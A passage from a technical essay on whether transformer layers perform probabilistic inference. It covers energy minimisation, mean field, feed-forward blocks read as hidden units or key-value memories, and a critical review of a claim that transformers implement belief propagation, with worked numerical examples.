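and it never raises $E_1$ if $\alpha\le1$. The fraction is softmax attention with an extra weight $\beta_j$ that penalises long vectors, and layer norm makes this weight constant. Setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives the average of the old vector and the attention output, which is a residual connection apart from the overall factor.

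This energy also defines a factor graph over continuous vectors, with joint density proportional to $\exp(-E_1)$. The minimum of the energy is the most probable joint state, so a stack of such layers searches for a mode rather than computing marginals.

The feed-forward block gets a quadratic energy $E_2$, whose gradient step multiplies each vector by a matrix. A ReLU then enforces a constraint that all entries be non-negative. Alternating the two steps resembles gradient descent on the sum of the energies, with an error because the second gradient is taken after the first step. Suppose both energies are smooth and strongly convex, with gradients $\nabla f$ for attention and $\nabla g$ for the feed-forward step, and let both steps have size $\alpha$, at most $1/L_h$, where $L_h$ is the fastest rate of change of the combined gradient $\nabla h$. Without the ReLU, the proof by Yang and colleagues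 guarantees descent when

$$\|\nabla f\|\le\frac{\|\nabla h\|}{\alpha L_g}.$$

$L_g$ is the corresponding rate for $\nabla g$. Near the joint minimum, $\nabla h$ approaches zero but $\nabla f$ usually does not, so the guarantee fails there.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Let $f=\tfrac12(y-1)^2$ and $g=\tfrac12(y+1)^2$, so that the sum $y^2+1$ has its minimum at zero. Steps of size 0.5 starting from 4 lead to 0.75, −0.06, −0.27 and finally −0.33. The combined energy falls from 17 to about 1.00 and then rises to 1.11. The example also shows that the theorem, as worded in the main text, claims too much. It compares $\nabla h$ with the error of the combined step rather than with $\nabla f$. Under that condition the energy should still fall from −0.27, but it rises.

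The ReLU also requires, roughly, that the entries of the vector be large compared with the gradient step. Since $E_1$ is not convex, the combined guarantee relies on its convex upper bound. The matrices must be symmetric, and the feed-forward block has one matrix instead of the standard two. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which builds on this result, also makes explicit that queries, keys and values must share one projection.

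Yang and colleagues measured the energy in 12-layer models of this restricted kind on two sets of film reviews. Averaged over 200 test samples, the energy fell at every layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. For the trained models they changed the term $\|Y\|^2$ to $\|Y-X\|^2$, where $X$ is the input, to keep the token vectors from degenerating. The new term adds the input again at every layer, much as Wu and Tu add the unary scores. The trained models in which the energy fell therefore have a term that standard transformers lack.

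More recent papers start from the residual connection. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) treats the residual stream as the current solution and the attention output as the direction of the next step. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) describes a pre-norm layer as two successive gradient steps, the first on an energy between tokens and the second on an energy for each token. Adding each update to a running total is correct for gradient descent, because gradients shrink to zero at a minimum. However, the blocks in *Momentum Streams* are learned substitutes for gradients, and their form alone doesn't make their outputs shrink.

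### Shared and separate weights

If all layers have the same weights, the potentials stay fixed and the stack can run repeated inference on one graph. Most transformers have separate weights for each layer, so under the probabilistic reading the potentials change from layer to layer. A step that lowers the free energy of one layer's model may raise the free energy of the next layer's model, and the beliefs have no common posterior to approach. The same problem arises if the layers are read as steps of expectation maximisation.

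Using separate weights for each layer can avoid repeated counting. In the example, if the first layer had a coupling of 0.5 and later layers had none, the means would stay at 0.462 and 0.227. A network could use each potential in only one layer this way, but its depth would then correspond to a sequence of different operations rather than a number of iterations.

Yang and colleagues note that, for any finite number of layers, shared weights can simulate separate ones. A wider vector could, for example, hold a different set of variables for each layer. Any stack can then count as repeated computation with one set of weights, so this description is not very informative unless the variables keep their meaning from layer to layer.

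Looped transformers satisfy the shared-weights condition by design. *Loop-$\mu$P* cites a proof that, for linear regression from examples in the input, the best looped transformer with linear attention performs several steps of a form of gradient descent. Shared weights can therefore implement an iterative algorithm, at least on a simple problem. *Parcae* (2026) reports that looping can make the residual stream explode in language models. It prevents this by limiting the spectral norm of the parameters that inject the input into the loop. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The resulting models outperform earlier looped models and ordinary transformers with the same data and parameter count.

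Running *Parcae*'s loop for more iterations at test time brings gains that level off exponentially. An unchecked running total would not produce this pattern. It is consistent with beliefs converging within one factor graph, but also with any other stable loop that approaches a fixed point, whether or not that point is a set of marginals.

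## What does the feed-forward block sum over?

A feed-forward block uses only the vector at its own position, so reading it as inference requires hidden variables that belong to a single position. Wu and Tu's basic CRF has no counterpart to the block, but in an appendix they add another variable for each word.

### A hidden feature for every word

In the version called single-split, each word has a hidden variable $G_i$ with $m$ possible values. Wu and Tu call these values global features, because they are the same for every sentence. A pairwise potential $\exp(B_{ka})$ measures how well feature $k$ fits label $a$. The mean-field update for $G_i$ averages the rows of the table $B$ over the current label beliefs, and the message back to the label averages $B$ over the features:

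$$Q_i'(k)=\mathrm{softmax}_k\Big(\sum_aQ_i(a)B_{ka}\Big),\qquad \text{message to label } a:\ \sum_kQ_i'(k)B_{ka}.$$

If the row vector $x$ holds the label beliefs of one word, the whole message is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(xB^\top)\,B.$$

The model adds this to the unary scores and the attention messages before it normalises the label beliefs. In the same row notation, a standard feed-forward block computes $\phi(xW_1)W_2$, which has the same overall form.

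Two other versions place the features differently. Dep-split gives every channel its own feature variable. All-dep adds no variable, but lets each selection variable choose either another word or one of the $m$ features. Wu and Tu found that none of these versions brought a significant improvement in their experiments, although Kuang and colleagues later used feature variables in their larger models.

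### What the exact sum gives

In single-split, $G_i$ is connected only to the label $Z_i$, and nobody observes it. Summing it out exactly leaves the factor $\sum_k\exp(B_{ka})$, which depends on the label but not on the word or the rest of the sentence. The variable therefore only shifts the unary scores:

$$S_{w_i,a}\ \longrightarrow\ S_{w_i,a}+\ln\sum_k\exp(B_{ka}).$$

Since $S$ is a free table, it could have included this shift from the start. Under exact inference, neither single-split nor dep-split can express anything the basic model cannot. The mean-field message changes with the sentence only because the label's own belief feeds back to it. This is the echo from the two-variable example, where $s_2$ also had no evidence of its own.

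Suppose a word is a noun with probability 0.6 and a verb with probability 0.4. One of two features has a score of 2 for nouns, the other has a score of 2 for verbs, and all other scores are 0. Both labels then get the same factor, $e^2+1$, so the exact probability of a noun stays at 0.6. The first mean-field message raises the estimate to 0.690, and further rounds raise it to 0.825.

A network can still make good use of this computation, because it is a flexible nonlinear function and training adjusts $B$ to improve the predictions. But its contribution beyond a constant is approximation error, so it is a poor example of a layer that gathers evidence by marginalisation.

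All-dep is different, because the features compete with the other words. Summing out one selection gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(T^{(c)}_{Z_i,Z_j}\big)+\sum_k\exp\big(B^{(c)}_{k,Z_i}\big),$$

which doesn't split into a part for the words and a part for the features. A label that fits some feature well depends less on the words around it. However, this version resembles attention with extra keys more than it resembles a separate feed-forward block.

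### Differences from a standard block

| | Standard block | Single-split message |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output matrices | Separate, $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Tied, $B^\top$ and $B$ |
| Nonlinear function | Acts on each unit separately | Softmax over all units |
| Placement | After attention | Alongside attention |
| Input | Normalised real vector | Probability vector over labels |

The matrices are tied for the same reason as in attention: both come from a single potential.

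The difference in placement is the easiest to accept. Mean field adds up all messages to a label at once, so the attention and feature messages are both computed from the previous beliefs. In talk slides, Wu and Tu compare this with GPT-J-6B, a language model that feeds the same input to its attention and feed-forward blocks and adds their outputs. Standard transformers also work when built this way, so the order of the two blocks is probably not essential.

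The softmax matters more because it makes the units' weights sum to one. If two units match the input equally well, each gets a weight of at most half. The table compares three functions for units with scores of 3, 3 and 0.

| Function | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Sigmoid | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| ReLU | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Trained blocks with ReLU units select many features at once. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a 16-layer language model with 4,096 units in each feed-forward block, between 10% and 50% of a block's units were active on a typical input. A single hidden variable with 4,096 mutually exclusive values therefore describes such a block badly, and separate yes-or-no variables fit better.

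### Many binary units

Replace $G_i$ with $m$ binary variables $h_1,\dots,h_m$, and give unit $k$ the log-potential $h_ku_k$, where $u_k=w_k\cdot x+b_k$. The vector $w_k$ holds the unit's weights and $b_k$ is its bias. Once $x$ is fixed, the units are independent, so the sum over all $2^m$ settings factorises:

$$\ln\sum_{h}\exp\Big(\sum_kh_ku_k\Big)=\sum_k\ln(1+e^{u_k}).$$

The function $\ln(1+e^u)$ is called softplus. It is close to zero for very negative $u$ and close to $u$ for large positive $u$, so it looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. But softplus is the log-potential left by the sum, and the message is its gradient with respect to $x$:

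$$\sum_k\sigma(u_k)\,w_k,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Each unit adds its weight vector in proportion to the probability that it is on. This is a feed-forward block with tied matrices and a sigmoid, and the units no longer compete.

If $x$ stands for a single label, the hidden units still carry no evidence, because each is connected to only one variable. They become useful when the vector at a position represents several variables. The model is then a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which every link joins a visible variable to a hidden one. A hidden unit can carry evidence between the visible variables on which it has nonzero weight.

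For example, let a position have two yes-or-no features, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each either 0 or 1, and one hidden unit with a weight of 2 on each and a bias of −3. Suppose we know that $s_1=1$ and have no direct evidence about $s_2$. The unit's input is −1 if $s_2=0$ and 1 if $s_2=1$, so summing over its two states gives

$$1+e^{-1}=1.368\quad\text{for }s_2=0,\qquad 1+e=3.718\quad\text{for }s_2=1.$$

The odds that $s_2=1$ are $e$ to 1, a probability of 0.731. If instead $s_1=0$, the same calculation gives 0.566, so the unit passes on information about $s_1$.

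Mean field starts with a belief of 0.5 about $s_2$. The expected input is $2+1-3=0$, so the unit is on with probability 0.5 and its message to $s_2$ is $0.5\times2=1$. This raises the belief to 0.731, which happens to be exactly right. In later rounds, the higher belief makes the unit more likely to be on, which raises the belief further, to 0.781. A layer that runs the calculation once avoids this error.

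### From binary units to ReLU

A sigmoid never exceeds one, whereas a ReLU has no upper limit. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, bridged this gap with copies. Take infinitely many binary units with the same weights and the same learned bias, and lower the bias of successive copies by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. As the input rises, more and more copies turn on. The expected number that are on is

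$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\sigma(u-i+0.5)\approx\int_0^\infty\sigma(u-t)\,dt=\ln(1+e^u).$$

The approximation is good because the sum evaluates the sigmoid at the midpoint of each unit interval. For $u=2$, the first four copies are on with probabilities 0.818, 0.622, 0.378 and 0.182, and the rest add 0.123 to the sum.

| Input $u$ | One binary unit | Shifted copies | Softplus | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
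| −2 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.123 | 2.127 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5.006 | 5.007 | 5 |

Since all copies share the weight vector $w_k$, their messages add up to about $\ln(1+e^{u_k})\,w_k$. Softplus now appears in the message itself, and replacing it with a ReLU gives a standard feed-forward block with tied matrices. The ReLU approximates softplus least accurately when $u_k$ is near zero. In the example with two features, the message from the shifted copies to $s_2$ would be 1.37, but with a ReLU it would be zero.

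The shifts are essential because if all $N$ copies had the same bias, the expected number that are on would be $N\sigma(u)$, which still levels off. Nair and Hinton found that such units did no better than single binary ones. With shifted copies, approximated by noisy rectified units, the error in recognising toys in cluttered images fell from 23.0% to 17.8% for a network with one hidden layer. They point out that rectified units preserve relative intensities: without biases or noise, doubling the input doubles the output, whereas it barely changes the output of a binary unit that is already almost certainly on.

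Summing out all the copies leaves a log-potential that grows like $\tfrac12u^2$. If the entries of $x$ are real numbers with the unary log-potential $-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, the joint distribution cannot be normalised once the length of $w_k$ exceeds 1, because the unit's log-potential then outweighs the unary term that keeps $x$ small. Discrete features avoid this problem. A feed-forward block has no such restriction on its weights, so even a tied ReLU block need not correspond to a valid distribution over real vectors.

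### Separate input and output matrices

In the models so far, a unit that detects a pattern adds the same pattern back. A trained transformer has separate input weights $w_k$ and output weights $v_k$. If they are unrelated, the block is not the gradient of any log-potential in $x$, because a gradient requires the effect of entry $a$ on output $b$ to equal the effect of entry $b$ on output $a$. If the units respond independently, this requires each $v_k$ to be a multiple of $w_k$.

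We can justify separate matrices by treating the old and new vectors as different variables. Suppose the layer observes $x$ and has to infer a new label, and let unit $k$ have the log-potential $h_k(w_k\cdot x+b_k+v_{ka})$ if that label is $a$. The unit now sits between something known and something unknown, so it can carry evidence even if the new vector represents only one label. Summing it out and expanding for small output weights gives

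$$\ln\big(1+e^{u_k+v_{ka}}\big)\approx\ln(1+e^{u_k})+\sigma(u_k)\,v_{ka}.$$

The first term is the same for every label and cancels. The second is the contribution of a sigmoid block with separate matrices. Summing shifted copies of the sigmoid gives softplus, which is approximately a ReLU. For $u_k=0$ and an output weight of 0.2 on one label, the exact change in that label's score is 0.105 and the approximation gives 0.100. For a weight of 2, the exact change is 1.434 and the approximation gives 1.000, so the approximation is accurate only for small weights.

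As with the one-term attention update, the price is that the layers no longer perform repeated inference on one joint distribution.

Another problem is that many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that cannot be the expected value of a hidden quantity $h$ with log-potential $hu$. The derivative of that expected value with respect to $u$ equals the variance of $h$, so the expected value cannot decrease as $u$ increases. Sigmoid, softplus and ReLU satisfy this condition, but GELU falls from zero to about −0.17 as its input rises to about −0.75, and increases only after that. A second set of hidden units with reversed output weights could produce the dip, but nothing else in the model requires them.

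Gated units fit this account less well. They multiply two projections of the input, so unit $k$ contributes $\phi(g_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x)v_k$ for learned vectors $g_k$ and $u_k$. A binary switch $h_k$ with log-potential $h_k(g_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x)$ would also produce products, but its probability of being on would depend on both projections, whereas the gate $\phi$ depends on only one. Neither Wu and Tu's variants nor the shifted copies account for the gated form.

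### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The comparison to attention predates the CRF. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors noted in 2017 that the block can be read as attention over stored keys and values. The columns of $W_1$ are the keys, and the rows of $W_2$ are the values.

In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues took this literally and merged the two blocks by adding a fixed set of learned key and value vectors, called persistent vectors, to the keys and values that attention computes from the text. Wu and Tu's all-dep variant follows this design. The persistent vectors take weight away from the text. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, two persistent keys with scores of 1.5 would take 45% of the weight from the three tokens. Geva and colleagues note that this design works in practice, but that we learn little from it about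 what an ordinary feed-forward block does.

They therefore sampled ten keys from each of the 16 layers of their model, which was trained on Wikipedia articles, and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while the higher layers had more keys for topics, such as television programmes. Because the students saw only the strongest activations, we cannot tell from these results whether intermediate activations behave like probabilities.

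To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which turns it into scores for the next token. They compared the highest-scoring token with the word that followed the key's strongest example. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The match was much better for some units. For example, one value's highest-scoring token was "part", and that word followed 92% of its key's top 50 examples.

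This is evidence against tied matrices, at least in the upper layers. A tied unit would reinforce the pattern it detected in the text, but these units add evidence about a different variable, the next token. That fits the model with separate old and new variables, in which values contribute to log-scores. The next section considers whether these contributions correctly add log-odds. A block's effect usually comes from its units in combination. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring token in the block's output was not the top-scoring token for any single unit.

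*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports the memory reading. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into interpretable features, so the finding in the title suggests that the block's own units are already a reasonable set of features.

However, the memory form alone does not imply inference. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* explains that any linear layer trained by gradient descent has a similar form. Each training step adds the product of an error signal and an input to the weights. The trained layer's response to a new input is therefore its initial response plus a sum of error signals, each weighted by the dot product of its training input with the new input. The training inputs act as keys and the error signals as values, even in networks for which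 nobody has proposed hidden variables.

### A correction for the echo

Matthias Bal's *Deep Implicit Attention* (2021) proposes a rival account in which the feed-forward block has no hidden variables of its own. Instead, attention performs a naive mean-field update and the feed-forward block subtracts the echo. The account is based on spin systems, the physicists' version of the model in the two-variable example. Tokens are vector-valued spins, the input acts as a field on each, and attention weights act as couplings.

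Bal starts from an adaptive form of the TAP equations. For vector spins, the total field on token $i$ is

$$X_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-V_im_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the input, $J_{ij}$ a matrix of couplings, $m_j$ the mean of spin $j$, and $V_i$ a matrix that measures how strongly the surroundings respond to token $i$. Computing $V_i$ takes time cubic in both the number of tokens and the vector size. Bal therefore replaces $V_im_i$ with a neural network applied to $m_i$ alone. If we then insert the naive mean-field value for $m_i$, we get a residual connection, an attention term and a position-wise network, in the order of a transformer layer. The post explicitly assigns the correction to the feed-forward block, as a hypothesis. Its small image classifier recognised handwritten digits with an accuracy of about 99.1%, so such a system is trainable, but that doesn't test what the block does in an ordinary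 transformer.

In the two-variable example, the TAP solution splits neatly into the two steps.

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own field plus incoming message | 0.593 | 0.225 |
| Correction subtracted | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Corrected mean | 0.450 | 0.186 |
| Exact mean | 0.462 | 0.214 |
| Mean field without correction | 0.563 | 0.274 |

These values are a fixed point, which a layer has to reach first. In the first round, the attention step gives means of 0.462 and 0.227. Inserting them into the correction, as Bal's one-step version does, changes the means to 0.372 and 0.184, which are both further from the exact values. The mean of $s_1$ was already right because no echo had returned yet, but the correction subtracts one anyway. A trained block could learn to delay the correction until later layers, but it would then have to determine how much of the stream is echo.

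The correction also depends on information that a position-wise block lacks. In the binary model, its size depends on the squared couplings and on how uncertain the neighbours' values are. The block receives only the combined result of attention, and two sets of attention weights can produce the same result but different corrections. In Bal's vector model, which has Gaussian spins, the correction is a matrix times $m_i$, and the matrix differs for every position. A feed-forward block, by contrast, is nonlinear and applies the same weights at every position.

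Decoders raise a more basic objection. They have the same feed-forward blocks as encoders, but their causal mask prevents any echo from returning. Bal's *Spin-Model Transformers* (2023) acknowledges that the earlier derivation requires symmetric couplings, and replaces it with a model in which spins at one time step depend on those at the previous step, which allows one-way couplings.

The same correction formula appears in the new model for a different reason. The field on a spin varies with the states of its neighbours, and naive mean field applies tanh to the average field when it should average tanh over the possible fields. For small fluctuations, the difference is the TAP term. With our numbers, if $s_1$ has a mean of 0.462, the correct mean for $s_2$ at the next step is 0.214. Naive mean field gives 0.227 and the corrected equation gives 0.191, so the correction again overshoots.

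*Transformers Are Secretly Collectives of Spin Systems*, a November 2021 post by Bal, suggests another role for the feed-forward block. Attention weights depend on the input, so changing the input changes the couplings as well as the fields. Differentiating the free energy with respect to a field then gives the mean of the spin plus a term for the changed couplings, and the block might approximate this extra term. But with that term added, the result would no longer be a mean under the model, so it would not determine a marginal. Bal presents the idea as something to investigate numerically.

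Neither kind of correction easily explains the size and contents of trained feed-forward blocks. In *Spin-Model Transformers*, the couplings fully determine the correction, so it needs no parameters of its own. In a standard transformer, Geva and colleagues put the feed-forward share at two-thirds of the parameters. Some of a block's capacity may still go into correcting attention, but the keys in their sample responded to such things as military bases and times of day, and such detectors would not help with either correction.

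## Is a transformer layer a round of belief propagation?

The derivations so far rely on mean-field inference or a single hidden variable. Belief propagation would be a better algorithm for a transformer to run, because it gives exact marginals on every tree. Two papers claim that transformers do run it. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) makes the claim for transformers with any weights, and *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) derives attention as an approximation to max-product belief propagation.

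### What a layer would have to send

In belief propagation, a variable sends a different message to each of its neighbours. On a fully connected graph of 100 tokens, that makes 9,900 messages per round, whereas an attention head computes only 100 value vectors. What position $i$ receives from position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,W_OW_Vz_j,$$

and only the number $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the recipient. The head can send the same vector more or less strongly to different positions, but it can't send them different content. With several heads, the content is a weighted sum of several such vectors, and again only the weights depend on the recipient.

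Each message must also sum over the sender's possible states, weighted by the factor between the two variables. If $\nu_j$ is what $j$ sends into the factor and $b_j$ is the current belief about $j$, the messages about state $a$ of the recipient are, on a log scale,

$$\text{belief propagation:}\ \ \ln\sum_bf(a,b)\,\nu_j(b),\qquad\quad\text{mean field:}\ \ \sum_bb_j(b)\ln f(a,b).$$

The mean-field message is linear in the sender's probabilities, so a matrix can compute it, and the head can add the messages from several neighbours. Belief propagation sums over states, takes a logarithm, and then adds across neighbours, but a head has no nonlinear function between the two sums. A matrix can compute the sum over states if the stream holds probabilities, but the head then adds messages that it should multiply. Adding the messages is correct if the stream holds log-scores, but then the matrix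 no longer gives the sum over states.

The correct message and the mean-field message can differ greatly. Suppose a variable has a field of 0.5 and a coupling of 2 to its neighbour. The correct message is $\tanh^{-1}(\tanh2\,\tanh0.5)=0.479$, while the mean-field message is $2\tanh0.5=0.924$. The correct message never exceeds the sender's field, because evidence can only weaken as it crosses a link, but the mean-field message here is nearly twice that field.

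A feed-forward block could apply the missing function at the sender, one layer earlier. This would work if the sender had the same coupling to all its neighbours, or if separate heads handled the different couplings.

*Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (2025) adds a true sum over states to the transformer as an extra step. The variables there are selections. The states of token $i$'s variable are the positions it might attend to, and its attention row $A_i$ gives their initial probabilities. The factor between two tokens' selections is 1 if both select the same position and $e^\lambda$ if they select different ones, so the message from $i$ about position $k$ is

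$$\sum_r\psi(r,k)A_{ir}=A_{ik}+e^\lambda(1-A_{ik}).$$

Multiplying this by $A_{jk}$ and normalising gives token $j$ a new attention row. For example, with $e^\lambda=2$ and $A_i=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, a row $A_j=(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ becomes $(0.517,0.358,0.126)$, which is more evenly spread. The step does not need recipient exclusion because it runs only once, and in the first round no variable has yet received anything that it could send back.

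### What happens without recipient exclusion

From the second round of belief propagation on, the message from $j$ to $i$ has to start from $j$'s score minus $i$'s contribution to it. But a value vector depends on all of $z_j$, including that contribution.

In the two-variable example, we can keep the correct sum over states and drop only the exclusion. The messages then start from the full scores:

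$$m_1=\tanh\!\big(0.5+\tanh^{-1}(0.462\,m_2)\big),\qquad m_2=0.462\,m_1.$$

| Round | With exclusion | Without exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.462, 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.536, 0.248 |
| 3 | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.548, 0.253 |
| Limit | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.550, 0.254 |

The first round is exact, and the echo begins after it. Mean field settles at 0.563 and 0.274, so summing correctly over states removes only a small part of its error in $s_1$, and most of the error comes from the missing exclusion.

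The error grows with the number of neighbours. In a long chain with a coupling of 1 on every link and no fields, every exact mean is zero. Without exclusion, each variable in the middle of the chain gets back its own influence from both neighbours, and the update has stable solutions with means of about $+0.95$ or $-0.95$. The network would then give one value of each of these variables a high probability without any evidence for it.

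An attention weight of zero from $s_1$ to $s_2$ would give the right result in the two-variable example, because everything in the score of $s_2$ came from $s_1$. But to find that weight, the head would need information about where the score came from. A network could handle the general case by keeping the latest message from each neighbour in a separate part of the vector and subtracting the right one before sending a message back, or by using one token for each directed link. Transformers trained on tree-shaped data can match the outputs of belief propagation, so the architecture doesn't rule the algorithm out. However, an ordinary layer does not perform it automatically.

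A decoder's causal mask prevents this direct echo, but evidence from the first token can still reach the third both directly and through the second, and the third token's update then counts it twice.

### The any-weights theorem

Coppola treats each token as a yes-or-no variable and reads one entry of its residual vector as the probability that the variable is true. Attention gathers the beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ of two neighbours, and the feed-forward block combines them into

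$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b\big),$$

where the logit converts a probability to log-odds. With $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$, the formula adds up two independent pieces of evidence from a neutral starting point. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 give $0.32/(0.32+0.12)=0.727$.

For any transformer with sigmoid units, Coppola then defines an "implicit factor graph". It has one variable per token, the attention weights define its edges, and $w_0$, $w_1$ and $b$ define its potentials. According to the theorem, each layer carries out one round of "weighted belief propagation" on this graph, whether the weights are trained, random or set by hand. Coppola reports checking the proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

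Coppola acknowledges that "the proof is definitional", since the graph is constructed so that the two computations coincide. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms it is given, but not whether those definitions describe belief propagation or a transformer that anyone uses.

Coppola anticipates the objection that the theorem merely restates a definition. The reply is that nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation, so it is informative to learn that the two are the same computation. That would be a good answer if the algorithm had an independent definition and the transformer turned out to match it. Coppola supports the reply with three claims, which are supposed to hold for any weights:

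- The feed-forward block computes the evidence-combining formula exactly. It does not, because a standard block has no logit.
- Attention puts each neighbour's belief into its own slot. This requires specially chosen weights. With arbitrary weights, a head averages many positions and mixes the entries of their vectors.
- The residual stream makes both inputs available before the update. This is true, but it is equally true of any network that computes a function of two inputs.

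The name "Bayesian network" is also a poor fit because a Bayesian network's directed edges must not form a cycle, but in an encoder two tokens can attend to each other.

### Three checks on the update formula

Coppola writes the feed-forward block as $\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)$, which applies a matrix directly to $x$ and contains no logit. If $x$ holds probabilities, the block has to approximate the logit. The logit has slope 4 at 0.5, so $\sigma(4(m_0+m_1-1))$ is a reasonable approximation near there. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 it gives 0.690 instead of 0.727, and for two beliefs of 0.99 it gives 0.981 instead of 0.9999. A wide enough block can do better over any limited range, but no finite block can be exact everywhere, because the logit grows without bound near 0 and 1 and a finite sum of sigmoids does not.

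If the stream stored log-odds, the input would not need a logit, but the outer sigmoid would then produce a probability that the next layer would again need to convert. The entries of a trained residual stream can also be negative or greater than 1, and such numbers have no logit. The residual connections that Coppola includes in the architecture can also push a belief above 1. If a token's own belief is 0.5 and the block adds 0.727, the entry becomes 1.227.

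The update also leaves out the factor table. For a pair of two-valued variables, this table has four entries $f_{ab}$, where $a$ is the neighbour's value and $b$ the recipient's. A neighbour that is true with probability $m$ should send a message with log-odds

$$\ln\frac{(1-m)f_{01}+m f_{11}}{(1-m)f_{00}+m f_{10}}.$$

Coppola's formula uses $\mathrm{logit}(m)$ instead, as if the two variables had to be equal. In our example, where $s_1$ is $+1$ with probability 0.731, the formula would give $s_2$ the same probability, but the correct value is 0.607.

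The adjustable weights do not make up for the missing factor table. If all four table entries are positive, the message from a neighbour that is certainly true has finite log-odds. With entries of 0.4 for agreement and 0.1 for disagreement, the log-odds are $\ln4=1.39$. But $w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m)$ grows without limit in magnitude as $m$ approaches 1, unless $w_0$ is zero. The formula matches an exact message only if $w_0$ is 0 (the neighbour is irrelevant), 1 (it must agree) or −1 (it must differ). For other weights, the "weighted belief propagation" in the theorem is not the algorithm that is exact on trees.

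Coppola starts every belief at 0.5, and the stated update with equal weights never changes them, because it turns two beliefs of 0.5 into $0.25/(0.25+0.25)=0.5$. For a graph with two variables and a table with $f_{00}=0.1$, $f_{01}=0.2$, $f_{10}=0.3$ and $f_{11}=0.4$, the exact probabilities that the variables are true are 0.7 and 0.6. Real belief propagation finds both in one round, because its messages are sums over the rows and columns of the table. A bias $b$ could move the answer away from 0.5, but $b$ is a fixed weight that is the same for every graph, while the table changes from graph to graph.

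### The explicit construction and the uniqueness claim

Coppola also claims that a transformer with hand-chosen weights can perform exact belief propagation on any given factor graph. In the published construction, every node becomes a token with eight entries. Entry 0 holds the belief, entries 1 to 4 hold the factor table, and entries 5 to 7 hold the node's type, its own index and a neighbour's index.

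The described attention heads do not fit this layout. The first head finds its target by comparing entry 1 of each token, which holds part of the factor table rather than an index. It writes the neighbour's belief into entry 4, which already holds another part of the table. The other head writes into entry 5, which holds the node type.

Comparing the index entries instead would not be enough, because the product of a positive query and an index is largest for the largest index, whether or not the two match. If five tokens have the indices 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a query of 0.25 scores highest with the last token. Coppola cites a lemma that the score peaks at the correct neighbour, but that would require a different encoding from the printed one. Even with a better encoding, the head could only approximate exact lookup, because a softmax with finite scores gives every position some weight.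 If the right token scores 10 points higher than each of 99 others, about 0.45% of the weight goes to the wrong ones.

These errors can probably be fixed with longer vectors, which could hold suitable position codes and separate slots. A correct construction would show that some weights implement belief propagation, but it would give little evidence about whether trained weights do.

Coppola handles factors with more than two arguments by breaking logical conjunctions and sums of log-odds into steps with two inputs each, so two heads suffice and only the depth grows. This decomposition works for those two kinds of factor, but it cannot represent all 1,024 freely chosen entries of a general factor on ten binary variables.

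The uniqueness theorem is the converse. Coppola claims that a sigmoid transformer must have $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$ if it computes exact posteriors for all inputs. This is easy to confirm for the formula above, because setting both inputs to 0.5 forces $b=0$, and setting one of them to 0.5 then forces the weight on the other to be 1. But this argument assumes that the network uses the formula and that the posterior always has this form. The further claim that the attention weights are unique is false for transformers in general, because doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged.

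Coppola concludes from the construction that a transformer with these weights cannot "hallucinate" on a tree-structured knowledge base, meaning it cannot give a proposition a probability different from its true marginal. This would follow if each layer performed correct belief propagation, but the update as stated returns 0.5 for every proposition.

### The two-variable experiment

Coppola trained an ordinary encoder with two layers, two heads and about 5,000 parameters to compute marginals on graphs with two variables and one factor. The 20,000 graphs had random table entries between 0.05 and 1, and Coppola held back 2,000 of them for testing. The mean absolute error on the test graphs was 0.00075. For one graph, the exact marginals were 0.7349 and 0.4366, and the network gave 0.7338 and 0.4346.

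The result is accurate, but the problem is easy, since each marginal is the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four. The stated update ignores the factor table, so if the network had learned that update, it would have output 0.5 every time from starting beliefs of 0.5. Its accuracy shows that it learned to use the table, so the result does not confirm, as Coppola claims, that gradient descent finds the weights in the proof.

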